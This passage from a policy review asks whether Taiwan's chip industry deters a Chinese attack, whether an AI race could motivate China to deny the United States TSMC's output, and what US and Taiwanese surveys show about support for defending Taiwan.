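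Unlike a statistical regression, this method does not produce an average effect, so the finding cannot be turned into a percentage reduction in the risk of war or a value for c. Because every case in the study is a crisis, the results are better evidence about whether a crisis over Taiwan would escalate than about whether one would start. There is also no close precedent for an attack on the main producer of a good that both the attacker and its chief rival need.

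Yanıkkaya and Tat, in *Can Global Value Chain Participation Mitigate Conflict Between Nations*, reach a similar conclusion from statistics on 188 countries. Pairs of countries with more value-chain trade between them had fewer conflicts, in every group of sectors. This supports the general idea that shared production goes with peace, but gives less support to the special importance of chokepoints, since the effect was not confined to goods that are hard to replace. The result may also partly reflect the fact that friendly countries are more likely to build supply chains together.

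Pham and Scholten argue that TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers deters China from attacking Taiwan. If TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they write, China would have an incentive to invade, seize the factories and catch up with the leading producers in one step. But TSMC needs lithography machines from the Netherlands, light sources and optics from Germany, design software mostly from the United States and chemicals from Japan. They call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields.

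This argument conflates two effects that the formula separates. If captured factories would be useless, Beijing cannot count them as part of V. That removes one reason to attack, but it does not raise the costs of an attack for a government that wants Taiwan for reasons of sovereignty. Suppliers add to those costs only if they would also cut off the mainland's own chip factories, which still use foreign machines, materials and software. Such a cutoff could do great damage, but export controls already restrict some of these supplies in peacetime, and China has been replacing foreign suppliers as a result.

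Pham and Scholten accept this last point and blame American policy for it. They would limit export controls to technology with direct military uses, and set end dates and clear conditions for removing them. They do not object to TSMC's plants in Arizona as long as the United States does not try to reproduce the whole supply chain at home. Their advice depends on their stated assumption that the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the short and long term. Someone who expects the greatest danger in the next few years could accept all their reasoning and still prefer to restrict China's technology now.

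### Why seized factories would stop working

The case against seizing the factories is stronger than the case that chips deter an attack altogether. McCallion, writing for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that the first problem would be the fighting itself. Even if no missile hit a factory, a sudden loss of power would harm the machines inside. A US congressional commission on China concluded in 2021 that uncontrolled shutdowns would damage equipment that could take months or years to repair or replace.

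China would then need people to run the plants. Much of what TSMC knows about getting a high share of working chips from each wafer is in its engineers' heads. Some engineers would leave and others might refuse to work, and McCallion doubts that an occupying government could keep enough of them.

China's hardest problem in running captured plants would be getting parts and materials. Besides ASML's lithography machines, the plants rely on equipment from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. McCallion cites an industry count of at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where production is geographically concentrated, most of them in the United States or allied countries. An embargo would cut the plants off from new machines, spare parts and specialised chemicals. Pham and Scholten write that ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced lithography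 machines remotely. Even a fully working factory would lose its customers, because Nvidia and Apple would be very unlikely to send it their next designs.

Some people in both countries have nevertheless taken the idea of seizing TSMC seriously. McCallion quotes a Chinese economist who said in 2022 that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But one economist's speech is weak evidence of what China's leadership plans, and the country's heavy spending on its own chip industry suggests that it does not expect to secure its chip supply by conquest.

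The obstacles would also shrink over time. The commission wrote about the "immediate term", but an occupier might have years. It could strip some machines to repair others and restart the older production lines first, since those need no extreme ultraviolet equipment. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine of its own before 2030. If China gets one, outsiders will have less power to keep captured factories idle. The embargo would also depend on the Netherlands, Germany and Japan all maintaining it, and Pham and Scholten worry that American tariff threats are already straining relations with Europe.

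For now, the hope of capturing a working chip industry is a poor reason to invade. None of these obstacles would matter to an attacker who wanted to deny the chips to the United States, because that would not require working factories.

### Threatening to destroy the factories

In November 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, two American scholars, McKinney and Harris (2021), proposed in *Broken Nest* that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories, making their loss certain if China invaded. The threat was part of a wider package intended to deter China without fighting a great-power war over Taiwan or abandoning it.

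Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwan should adopt a broken nest policy and destroy TSMC* describes a proposal for Taiwan to deter China by threatening to destroy its own chip factories if invaded. The proposal stems from doubts that American military threats would still work, because China might win a war over the island. It aims to deter by punishment, so that even a successful invasion would leave China worse off. Chinese industry would go short of chips for years, and the economic damage could weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. Because Beijing might not believe that Taiwan would go through with it, the suggested plan includes an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed.

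A response from the Council on Foreign Relations called the threat to destroy the factories unnecessary and counterproductive. The threat is at least partly unnecessary if captured factories would stop working anyway. Blowing them up would mainly rule out a restart some years later.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that destroying TSMC could help China win, because Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles. It recommends a chip embargo instead. The governments imposing an embargo could also offer to lift it if China withdraws, whereas destroying the factories would leave China no such incentive to stop. But export controls already restrict China's access to some chips, particularly AI chips, which weakens the threat of an embargo.

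Credibility is the most serious difficulty. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Gaurav Yadav and Robert Reason concluded that the idea had limited credibility. Taiwan's leaders would have to wreck the country's most important industry while they might still hope to win the war or negotiate. An automatic system could act without their decision, but a false alarm could then destroy the factories in peacetime.

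Elbridge Colby has argued that the United States should not leave it to Taiwan to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invades. Tom's Hardware reported his view in *Trump nominee favors 'destroying TSMC' fabs if China invades Taiwan*, when he was President Trump's nominee for the Pentagon's top policy post. Beijing might find an American threat easier to believe than a Taiwanese one, because the United States would not be destroying its own factories. The United States would still lose most of its supply of AI chips, although that loss will shrink as production in Arizona grows.

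The threat also conflicts with the second route to deterrence. If the factories are sure to be gone soon after an invasion starts, the United States no longer has a chip supply to fight for. In the illustrative example with export controls in place, suppose the threat raises c from 5 to 15 but lowers q from 0.5 to 0.3. The result moves from −5 to −3, so deterrence is slightly weaker. Other numbers would give a different answer, but the threat strengthens deterrence only if the gain from frightening China exceeds the loss from giving Americans less reason to intervene.

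McKinney and Harris later put less weight on any single threat. In *Deterrence Gap* (2024), they argue that deterrents weaken over time and that Taiwan needs several that reinforce one another. The threat to cut off or destroy the chip supply fits this pattern well, since it will frighten Beijing less as Chinese factories improve.

### Would the United States fight for chips?

If the first route is weak for AI chips, most of their deterrent value depends on American intervention. McCallion argues that chips cannot justify intervention. He cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a year of severe war would reduce American GDP by 5–10% and China's by 25–35%. He reasons that if losing Taiwan's chips would be too expensive for a country to bear, a war with China would be far more so. He wrote this in 2022, before most of the AI boom, and a chip cut-off would cost the United States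 more today. But the GDP figures do not include deaths or the risk of nuclear war, and fighting would probably not save the factories.

McCallion also doubts that chips would deter Beijing. If the economic cost would deter China's leaders, he expects them to wait until China can make its own chips. If they are willing to risk war with the United States, a chip shortage will not stop them.

The second half of this argument is too simple. The drawbacks of an attack add up, and one more could deter a government that is close to undecided. The first half actually supports the shield, because if China waits for self-sufficiency, it does not attack in the meantime, and McCallion himself wants Washington to gain time while it finds other sources of chips.

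Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, considers the AI-era investments and similarly argues that protecting TSMC's factories in Taiwan cannot be a reason for the United States to enter a war with a nuclear-armed and highly motivated China.

Both writers mainly argue about what the United States should do, but deterrence depends on what Beijing expects it to do. Governments sometimes fight for bad reasons, and McCallion and Goldstein wrote partly because they feared that the chip argument was persuading people in Washington. Their fear is some evidence that the second route can help deter an attack. But Chinese planners can make the same cost comparison and may conclude that an American president would make it too. As McCallion points out, they have also prepared for American intervention for decades, so q was probably well above zero before AI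 chips existed, and the chips have at most raised it further.

Goldstein also fears that chip factories in the United States will make Americans more willing to fight for the ones in Taiwan. This is the opposite of the usual view of reshoring, which the illustrative example is based on. He writes that TSMC's huge investment in Arizona may come to look like a "large bribe" that ties American prosperity to a Taiwanese company and helps draw the United States into a war. Some of the Taiwanese experts in Domino Theory's article expect the same effect and welcome it.

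The evidence that TSMC's investment in Arizona brought Washington and Taipei closer is thin. Domino Theory counts at least 41 notifications to Congress of new arms sales to Taiwan after talks on an Arizona plant began in 2017, compared with 27 in the previous decade. That increase fits the claim, but Chinese military activity around Taiwan also increased in those years, and Washington might well have sold more weapons for that reason alone.

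## How an AI race could give China a reason to attack

American dependence on Taiwan's chip factories may help deter a Chinese attack, but it also gives China a way to hurt the American AI industry. An attack for that purpose would aim to deny the United States the factories' chips, so it could succeed even if the factories never worked again.

### The denial argument

Two publications from 2025 contain most of the argument. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, consider how competition over AI might change China's plans for Taiwan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a national strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Put together, their reasoning has four premises:

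1. Advanced AI may give one country a decisive advantage over its rivals.
2. The American lead in AI rests on chips from Taiwan.
3. American export controls keep China from buying most of those chips.
4. A halt in Taiwanese production would therefore hurt the United States more than China.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, but it would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons, because its AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers or help it shoot down incoming missiles. They also expect economic power to depend more and more on how many AI chips a country has, since each chip can run software that does the work of employees.

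Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite Chinese executives as evidence that China is short of chips. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that nobody would deny that China's computing power was limited. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which had matched leading American models with far fewer chips, later had to delay a new model because it lacked computing power.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States committed in its CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. China could therefore cope better than the United States with the loss of Taiwan's factories, and they think an invasion could even turn the West's advantage in AI chips into a decisive Chinese one.

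Only Powers-Riggs and Bresnick conclude from this that China might attack sooner. If Chinese leaders feared that the United States was about to gain a lead they could not overcome, they could bring forward their plans for Taiwan to pursue both unification and a more equal AI race. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to be Beijing's main consideration. Hendrycks and colleagues cite many analysts' view that China has at least a 10% chance of invading Taiwan within a decade, but do not attribute that risk to AI, and advise building chip factories elsewhere.

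China might not need to invade Taiwan to stop TSMC from making chips. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for over two decades, argued in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026 that Chinese missiles could easily destroy TSMC. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he wrote, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board". But a missile strike alone would not bring Taiwan under Chinese rule, which would matter more to Beijing than destroying TSMC. It would also carry much of the same risk of war with the United States as an invasion.

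### Preventive war

A preventive war is one that a country starts now because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained how rational governments can end up fighting one even though both would prefer a peaceful settlement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's 2006 work as the standard example of how a shift in power can make bargaining fail, even when each side knows everything relevant about the other.

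Suppose China and the United States must divide a stake worth 1 in each of two periods. If they go to war, each side loses 0.1 from the fighting, and the winner takes the whole stake in both periods. China's chance of winning is 0.7 now, so a war now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to China.

If China's chance of winning will fall to 0.2, it can expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war in the second period, so the United States has no reason to offer it more than that. Even if China got the entire stake in the first period, peace would be worth at most 1.1, which is less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights. If its chance will fall only to 0.5, the second-period offer rises to 0.4, peace can be worth 1.4, and China has no reason to fight. With these numbers, China prefers war whenever it expects its chance to fall below 0.4.

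Both countries could do better than fighting. A settlement worth 1.35 to China would leave 0.65 for the United States, which could expect only 0.5 from a war. But China can receive at most 1 in the first period, so the United States would have to hand over the other 0.35 in the second. By then, 0.1 would be enough to keep the peace, so China has no reason to trust a promise of more. Fearon and Powell call this a commitment problem.

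In this example, with China's chance falling to 0.2, its losses from war would have to exceed 0.4 before peace became the better choice. That is a lot for a short conventional war, but losses in a nuclear war could be many times the stake. The theory is therefore more worrying if Chinese leaders think they can keep the fighting limited.

Uncertainty also reduces the danger of an attack. Patell and Guest point out that China may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten China's survival. If China thinks its chance of winning is as likely to stay at 0.7 as to fall to 0.2, peace can be worth 1.35, and China does not attack. War would look better only if China thought the fall was more than 60% likely. American policy could therefore reduce the danger without fully reassuring China.

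### What denial would do to computing power

Another invented example shows what China might gain from denial. American compute starts at 100 and doubles every year, while Chinese compute starts at 20 and grows by 40% a year. If China stops production in Taiwan at the start, the United States can add only 10 a year from other factories.

| Years from start | Chinese compute | US compute, normal supply | US–China ratio | US compute after denial | US–China ratio after denial |
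|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 5.0 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 28 | 200 | 7.1 | 110 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 39 | 400 | 10.2 | 120 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 55 | 800 | 14.6 | 130 | 2.4 |

After three years, the American advantage is about 15 to 1 with normal supply and about 2.4 to 1 after denial. Denial greatly improves China's relative position without giving it any extra chips. But China is still behind, and at these rates it would not overtake the United States until the seventh year, by which time the United States would probably have built new factories.

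An older forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), similarly predicted that losing TSMC's output would delay the most powerful AI by years, while production moved to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad. It added that the risk of war alone could slow chipmaking by discouraging investment in Taiwan. In principle, then, China could get some of the benefit of cutting off Taiwan's chips just by making threats. There is little sign so far that the risk of war is deterring investment, since TSMC is still expanding quickly on the island.

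The calculation includes the chips already installed in American data centres but doesn't account for how their use and condition could change. In an emergency, companies could move chips from consumer services to research or military work, so the most important projects might lose little computing power at first. Over time, old chips would fail or become outdated.

The table also leaves out algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in software and training methods that let a developer do more with the same chips. A brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes how DeepSeek worked around the slow connections between the Nvidia chips it could legally buy by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. If both countries made such gains at the same rate, the ratio of their effective computing power would stay the same. If having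 fewer chips led China to make them faster, it would have less need for denial.

The largest omission is China's own losses in a war. The table assumes Chinese chip production would keep growing as before, but China's factories still use foreign machines and materials that an embargo would cut off. If Chinese compute stopped growing, the ratio after three years would be 6.5 to 1, which is worse for China than at the start. The premise that denial would hurt the United States more is probably right about the supply of new AI chips in the first few years, but it is much less certain once China's other losses are counted.

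### Do Chinese leaders think AI is decisive?

Denial would give Beijing enough reason to go to war only if its leaders think that AI could decide the balance of power. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether Xi Jinping and other top leaders think the world is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. China seems more interested in using AI in areas such as robotics, and some of its researchers are pursuing "brain-inspired" designs instead of ever larger language models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

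Chinese policy towards foreign suppliers fits this view. The proposed ban on using foreign foundries would slow China's AI companies in the next few years in return for more independence later. A government that expected the AI race to be decided in those years would be unlikely to consider such a ban.

But Chinese views could change quickly. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that progress in American laboratories, continued export controls and heated American rhetoric could force a reassessment. The Chinese military also seems to pay attention to American AI companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power, even though a private company built it.

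In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He thinks Chinese spies would probably follow American progress closely. But he also thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than those in the United States that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so China could be taken by surprise, in which case it would have no time for a preventive war.

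Chinese leaders could also believe that AI will be enormously important but won't make their nuclear weapons useless. Fearon takes this position in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), where he expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If Chinese leaders agree, they may worry about losing influence and wealth to the United States, but they have much less reason to risk a nuclear war to prevent that.

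### The narrowing gap between American and Chinese models

Hsiao reports in her Council on Foreign Relations article that the United States is generally thought to lead China in AI by a matter of months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model good enough to unsettle Washington and Wall Street. In the two-period example, a country that expects to keep up does not expect its chance of winning to fall much, so it has little reason to fight now. Delaney likewise lists China's confidence that it can follow closely behind as a reason not to attack American AI projects.

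In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept that China might hold back from attacking if it thought its chance of winning the race was good enough, but warn that this would require a dangerously close race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. When they are nearly level, each fears that the other might get there first more than it fears a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, so both race. This is a reason to expect less caution from evenly matched rivals, but not to expect one to attack the other's chip supply.

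The present gap between models may also be a poor guide to the future one. A small lead could grow suddenly in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better systems ever faster. Even two countries with equally good models are not equally powerful if one can run 15 times as many copies. Delaney similarly argues that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

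The narrowing gap therefore weakens the motive for denial more if the quality of the best models matters most than if the number of chips does. So far Chinese companies have stayed close with far fewer chips, which is some evidence that quality matters. But countries have not yet used AI on a scale that would test how much the number of chips matters.

### Reshoring and the closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also argue that denial may work only for a limited time. They do not expect the United States to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. An attack on Taiwan would do less damage to American AI once factories elsewhere can meet more of the demand, so if China ever attacks for this reason, it has an incentive to do so before then.

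In the compute example, suppose factories outside Taiwan could supply half of the chips the United States planned to add. After three years of denial, the United States would have 450 units of compute instead of 130. Its advantage over China would be about 8 to 1, so China would gain much less from the same war.

The political calendar adds to the concern. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. A Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028. The order does not mean Xi has decided to attack, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also list reasons for him to wait. China's economy is fragile, and its armed forces have little combat experience and have been through corruption scandals.

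RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022), which favoured moving chip production out of Taiwan, conceded that doing so would "quite possibly" give China an extra incentive to invade soon. It still recommended moving production quickly, arguing that the military balance would keep shifting in China's favour and that the risk would be greater later.

If that military forecast is right, it is also the strongest reason to doubt that the window is closing. A country that expects to become stronger should wait. In the two-period example, if China's chance of winning will rise from 0.7 to 0.8, peace can be worth 1.7 to it, compared with 1.3 for war. China's own chip industry is also growing, so each year of waiting reduces what it would lose in a war. The window matters only if Chinese leaders expect American gains from AI to outweigh both trends.

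China's opportunity to deny the United States AI chips by attacking Taiwan would also shrink slowly, because most American demand would still depend on Taiwan for years after the first complete production line opened in Arizona. China would therefore have no obvious deadline for deciding whether to attack. Reshoring probably creates some incentive to act early, but it seems to add little to the political reasons for choosing one year over another.

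### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

Most recent work treats such a war as possible but unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

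The finding about monopolies shifts some of the concern from China to the United States. If the United States developed AGI first, it could plausibly attack Chinese data centres or chip factories to protect its monopoly. It would have no reason to destroy the Taiwanese factories that supply it.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that either country would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to stop the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine two nuclear powers going to war over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a change in the balance of power. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

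That condition is a particular problem for the denial argument. By the time China could see an intelligence explosion under way, the United States would already have installed the chips running it. Halting Taiwanese production would limit how far the explosion could go, but would not stop it. To get the full benefit, China would have to attack years earlier, when it had much weaker evidence that AI would be decisive.

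China also has other ways to slow American AI. Delaney's list ranges from cyberattacks and covert sabotage of data centres, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high above the United States. He estimates a 60% chance that China would take some such action that delayed American AI by at least six months if it expected to lose nearly all its power. His list doesn't include strikes on Taiwan, but he says attacks on American AI facilities would seem less extreme if China and the United States were already fighting over the island.

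Taiwan's advanced factories would be easier to hit than most of these targets because they are few and well within range of Chinese missiles. By contrast, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attack on Taiwan would still face the essay's other objection, that there is no obvious level of AI progress at which to attack and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war.

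Simulations suggest more danger than these analyses do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes a game in which players act as governments and companies during rapid AI progress. In about a third of the most recent sessions, computing power was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan and led the Chinese player to invade and take TSMC's factories. Because the game was designed to explore an AI race, players had reason to put AI ahead of the many other things a real government would consider. Katzke and Futerman cite the same game as evidence that countries losing a race may turn to war, so their warning is not independent support for the game's results.

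Rendall and colleagues also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, whatever started the crisis. This claim is more modest, and easier to accept, than the idea that China would plan a war to deny the United States chips. Military AI could leave leaders less time to decide. It is also harder to count than ships or missiles, so both sides could overestimate their chances of winning. In such a crisis, the chance to cut off America's chip supply might give Chinese officials who already wanted to fight another argument for war.

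### Would selling chips to China lower the danger?

If being cut off from Taiwanese chips gives China a reason to deny them to others, the United States could reduce the danger by letting China buy more of them. When Washington was tightening its export controls, the former Taiwanese legislator Jason Hsu warned that cutting China off entirely from advanced chips could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading" (Hsu 2022).

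Thompson has developed this into a policy proposal. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in Stratechery in February 2025, he blamed American restrictions for weakening China's dependence on Taiwan. He wants Nvidia to sell chips to China, and TSMC to manufacture for Huawei and other Chinese companies. He would also ban the sale of chipmaking machines to Chinese factories, so that China continues to need Taiwan.

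Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees. When the United States moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, he called it "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from the restrictions, but his objection does not depend on that. If AI can give a country a decisive military advantage, selling China the chips to build it could be more dangerous than leaving China with a reason to attack Taiwan.

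Thompson would accept a smaller American compute advantage in exchange for a lower risk of war, while Amodei wants to protect the advantage. In the compute example, if chip sales raised China's growth from 40% to 80% a year, China would have about 117 units of compute after three years, and the American advantage would be about 7 to 1 instead of 15 to 1. An attack on Taiwan would end the sales and, on the earlier assumptions, bring the ratio down to 2.4 to 1. China would have much less to gain from the attack, but only because the United States had already given up about half of its advantage.

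Using chip sales as reassurance also has practical problems. If a war began, China would keep using the chips it had already bought, so large sales could amount to a stockpile. Contracts with TSMC would create a more lasting dependence, because a war would cut off future deliveries. But American export rules change too often for Beijing to rely on either kind of supply. The proposed ban on foreign foundries suggests China might refuse the dependence Thompson wants it to have.

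Patell and Guest consider a different form of reassurance, in which the United States keeps its lead but convinces China that it would not use that lead to threaten China's survival. The United States could, for example, make public commitments or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow. They see two main difficulties. A country with overwhelming power might gain so much by breaking its promise that no ordinary penalty would stop it, and the officials who made the promise might change their minds or leave office.

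Chip sales partly avoid these difficulties because they change the balance of power. In the two-period example, they would limit the fall in China's chance of winning, so China would need less faith in American promises about the second period. But it would still have to believe that the sales would continue. A limited and predictable supply might reassure Beijing more than large sales that the next president could cancel, and the United States would give up less of its lead.

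## Surveys and experiments on chips and support for defending Taiwan

If AI chips help deter an attack on Taiwan, they do so mostly by making American intervention more likely. Researchers can't test in advance what a president would do, so they have tested whether chips affect American voters' support for defending Taiwan. They have also asked voters in Taiwan what they would give up to keep the island's lead in chipmaking.

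### Two experiments on Americans

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of a text and compare their answers. The groups are otherwise alike, so any large difference in answers is probably due to the text.

*Chips and democracy* (Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao, 2025) reports two such experiments on when Americans would support military intervention on behalf of another country. The experiments compared the effect of the country being a democracy with the effect of its ability to make advanced chips. One took place during a severe global chip shortage and the other after supply had stabilised.

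During the shortage, advanced chip production raised support for intervention. The increase was statistically significant, meaning that it was unlikely to be due to chance, but not necessarily large. The effect was weaker once supply had stabilised, while a country's being a democracy had a more consistent effect. Lin and colleagues see some support for the silicon shield, but doubt that chips alone reliably make a country safer in the eyes of the American public.

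The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each one. Participants were randomly assigned to read about chips, but not to answer during the shortage, and other events between the surveys could also have changed people's views. Still, it is plausible that people care more about chip factories when they have trouble buying things that contain chips.

The shortage of AI chips in 2026 mainly affects TSMC's customers, and few voters notice it directly. American opinion today may therefore be closer to the results of the experiment with stable supply. A war over Taiwan would cause a severe shortage, so support for intervention might rise after the fighting began. That rise would help Taiwan during the war, but it would deter Beijing from attacking only if Beijing foresaw it.

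Support also rose when the country had built advanced chip plants in the United States, which Lin and colleagues think may reflect fairness and partnership as well as strategic interest. This is better evidence than a count of arms sales that TSMC's Arizona plants could tie the United States more closely to Taiwan. But a survey respondent who reads about a new plant learns mainly that the other country has done the United States a favour. A president would also know how many chips the United States could make without Taiwan, and that number will grow as the plants open.

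Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes a similar experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Participants read about an invasion and said whether they would send their country's military to stop it. The researchers varied whether the invaded country was an ally, whether it was a democracy, whether the participant's country had high security and economic stakes, and whether intervening would be costly. A formal alliance raised support, especially in NATO countries. Taiwan has no formal alliance with the United States, so it lacks one of the things that make the public more willing to fight.

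### What Taiwanese voters would pay to keep the lead

The silicon shield also depends on Taiwan staying ahead in chipmaking, which may require policies that cost its citizens money. Scott Singer tested their willingness to pay in *The Rally-Around-the-Chips Effect*, a chapter of his Oxford thesis. He surveyed 2,501 people in Taiwan between 31 May and 20 June 2024 through an online panel run by National Taiwan University, with quotas for age, gender and district.

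All participants read that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips and that many people believe this helps protect it from external threats. All but the control group also read that either the United States or China was investing billions of dollars in its own chip industry and could overtake Taiwan as soon as 2029 or 2034. Singer then asked participants whether they would support restricting chip exports if it raised the cost of living by 10%.

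About half of the control group said yes, compared with 59% of those who had read about China. Reading about American competition made no significant difference. Singer also told some participants that the United States was bringing in foreign manufacturers, and that made no significant difference either.

Differences between parties' voters were much larger than the effect of the text. Singer's model predicts that, among people in their forties in the control group, 69% of voters for the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) would accept the higher cost of living, compared with 41% of voters for the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, which favours closer ties with China. When Singer analysed each party's voters separately, the warning about China had a significant effect only among DPP voters. Support also differed by age, with 66% of people aged 70 or over willing to pay,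 compared with 47% of those in their twenties. A change of government could therefore weaken support for costly export controls more than any news about Chinese factories would strengthen it.

The costs in the experiment were hypothetical, and only two-thirds of those who read about a competitor could later remember which country it was. The text they read did not explain how export controls would keep a competitor from catching up. Above all, Singer asked about paying for export controls, not for defence, and he recommends a separate study of what people would pay for defence. In other surveys by the political economist Wen-Chin Wu, described in APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, Taiwanese support for more defence spending fell sharply when the question mentioned higher taxes.

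*The Rally-Around-the-Chips Effect* also reports why Taiwanese people think the United States might defend Taiwan and why China might invade. When participants ranked five possible reasons for the United States to defend Taiwan, 40% put dependence on chips first, more than chose any other reason. Only 19% put it first as a reason for China to invade, behind Xi Jinping's personal ambition (38%) and turmoil within China (21%). The 40% may be too high, because even the control group had just read that many people believe chips protect Taiwan.

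### Why polls of Americans disagree

Taken at face value, ordinary polls suggest that chips are the most persuasive argument for defending Taiwan. Pollsters interviewed 1,257 adults in late May and early June 2025 for the Ronald Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), and 70% said they would support the United States "taking military actions to defend Taiwan" after an invasion or blockade. The pollsters then presented reasons for defending Taiwan and asked whether each made people more likely to support committing US forces. Chips ranked first, at 71%, and Taiwan's elected government ranked last, at 60%.

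The first-place ranking means little. The pollsters split the sample and gave each half, about 630 people, only three of the six reasons, so the margin of error is about four percentage points. Three other reasons scored 69% or 70%, including the defence of allies such as Japan and the message that abandoning Taiwan would send about American friendship.

Democracy's last place is harder to explain by chance, and it seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues' experiment compared people who had read a fact with people who had not. The Ronald Reagan Institute asked people to judge how a reason affected them, so anyone who already supported Taiwan could answer "more likely" every time. Those who already knew that Taiwan was a democracy may also have felt they had learned nothing new.

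Overall support rose from 70% to 78% after respondents heard reasons to defend Taiwan. According to the Taipei Times, it rose by ten points among Republicans and six among Democrats. The chip argument cannot explain the whole increase, because half the sample never heard it. No respondents heard a reason against fighting, such as the risk of nuclear war.

Another Reagan Institute survey, published in December 2025, found 60% support for committing US forces, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Americans Back US Military Fighting for Taiwan if China Invades* (2025). Asked why the United States should protect Taiwan, 23% of respondents cited commitments to key partners, 16% democracy and sovereignty, and 14% economic concerns, according to Taiwan News. Economic concerns presumably include chips. Many Americans may therefore find the chip argument convincing when they hear it, even if it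 is not their own main reason.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation that has surveyed Americans on foreign policy since 1974, found much less support for fighting. In its July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults, published as *Americans Grow More Supportive of Aiding Taiwan in a China Crisis* (2025), 43% favoured sending US troops to help Taiwan fight off an invasion and 51% were opposed. Many more supported sending weapons (63%) or food and medical supplies (77%).

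"Military actions" could mean air strikes, submarines or escorts for cargo ships, while "sending US troops to Taiwan" suggests soldiers fighting and dying on the island. A person could support the first and oppose the second without contradiction. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap between 70% and 43%, though the two organisations also used different samples.

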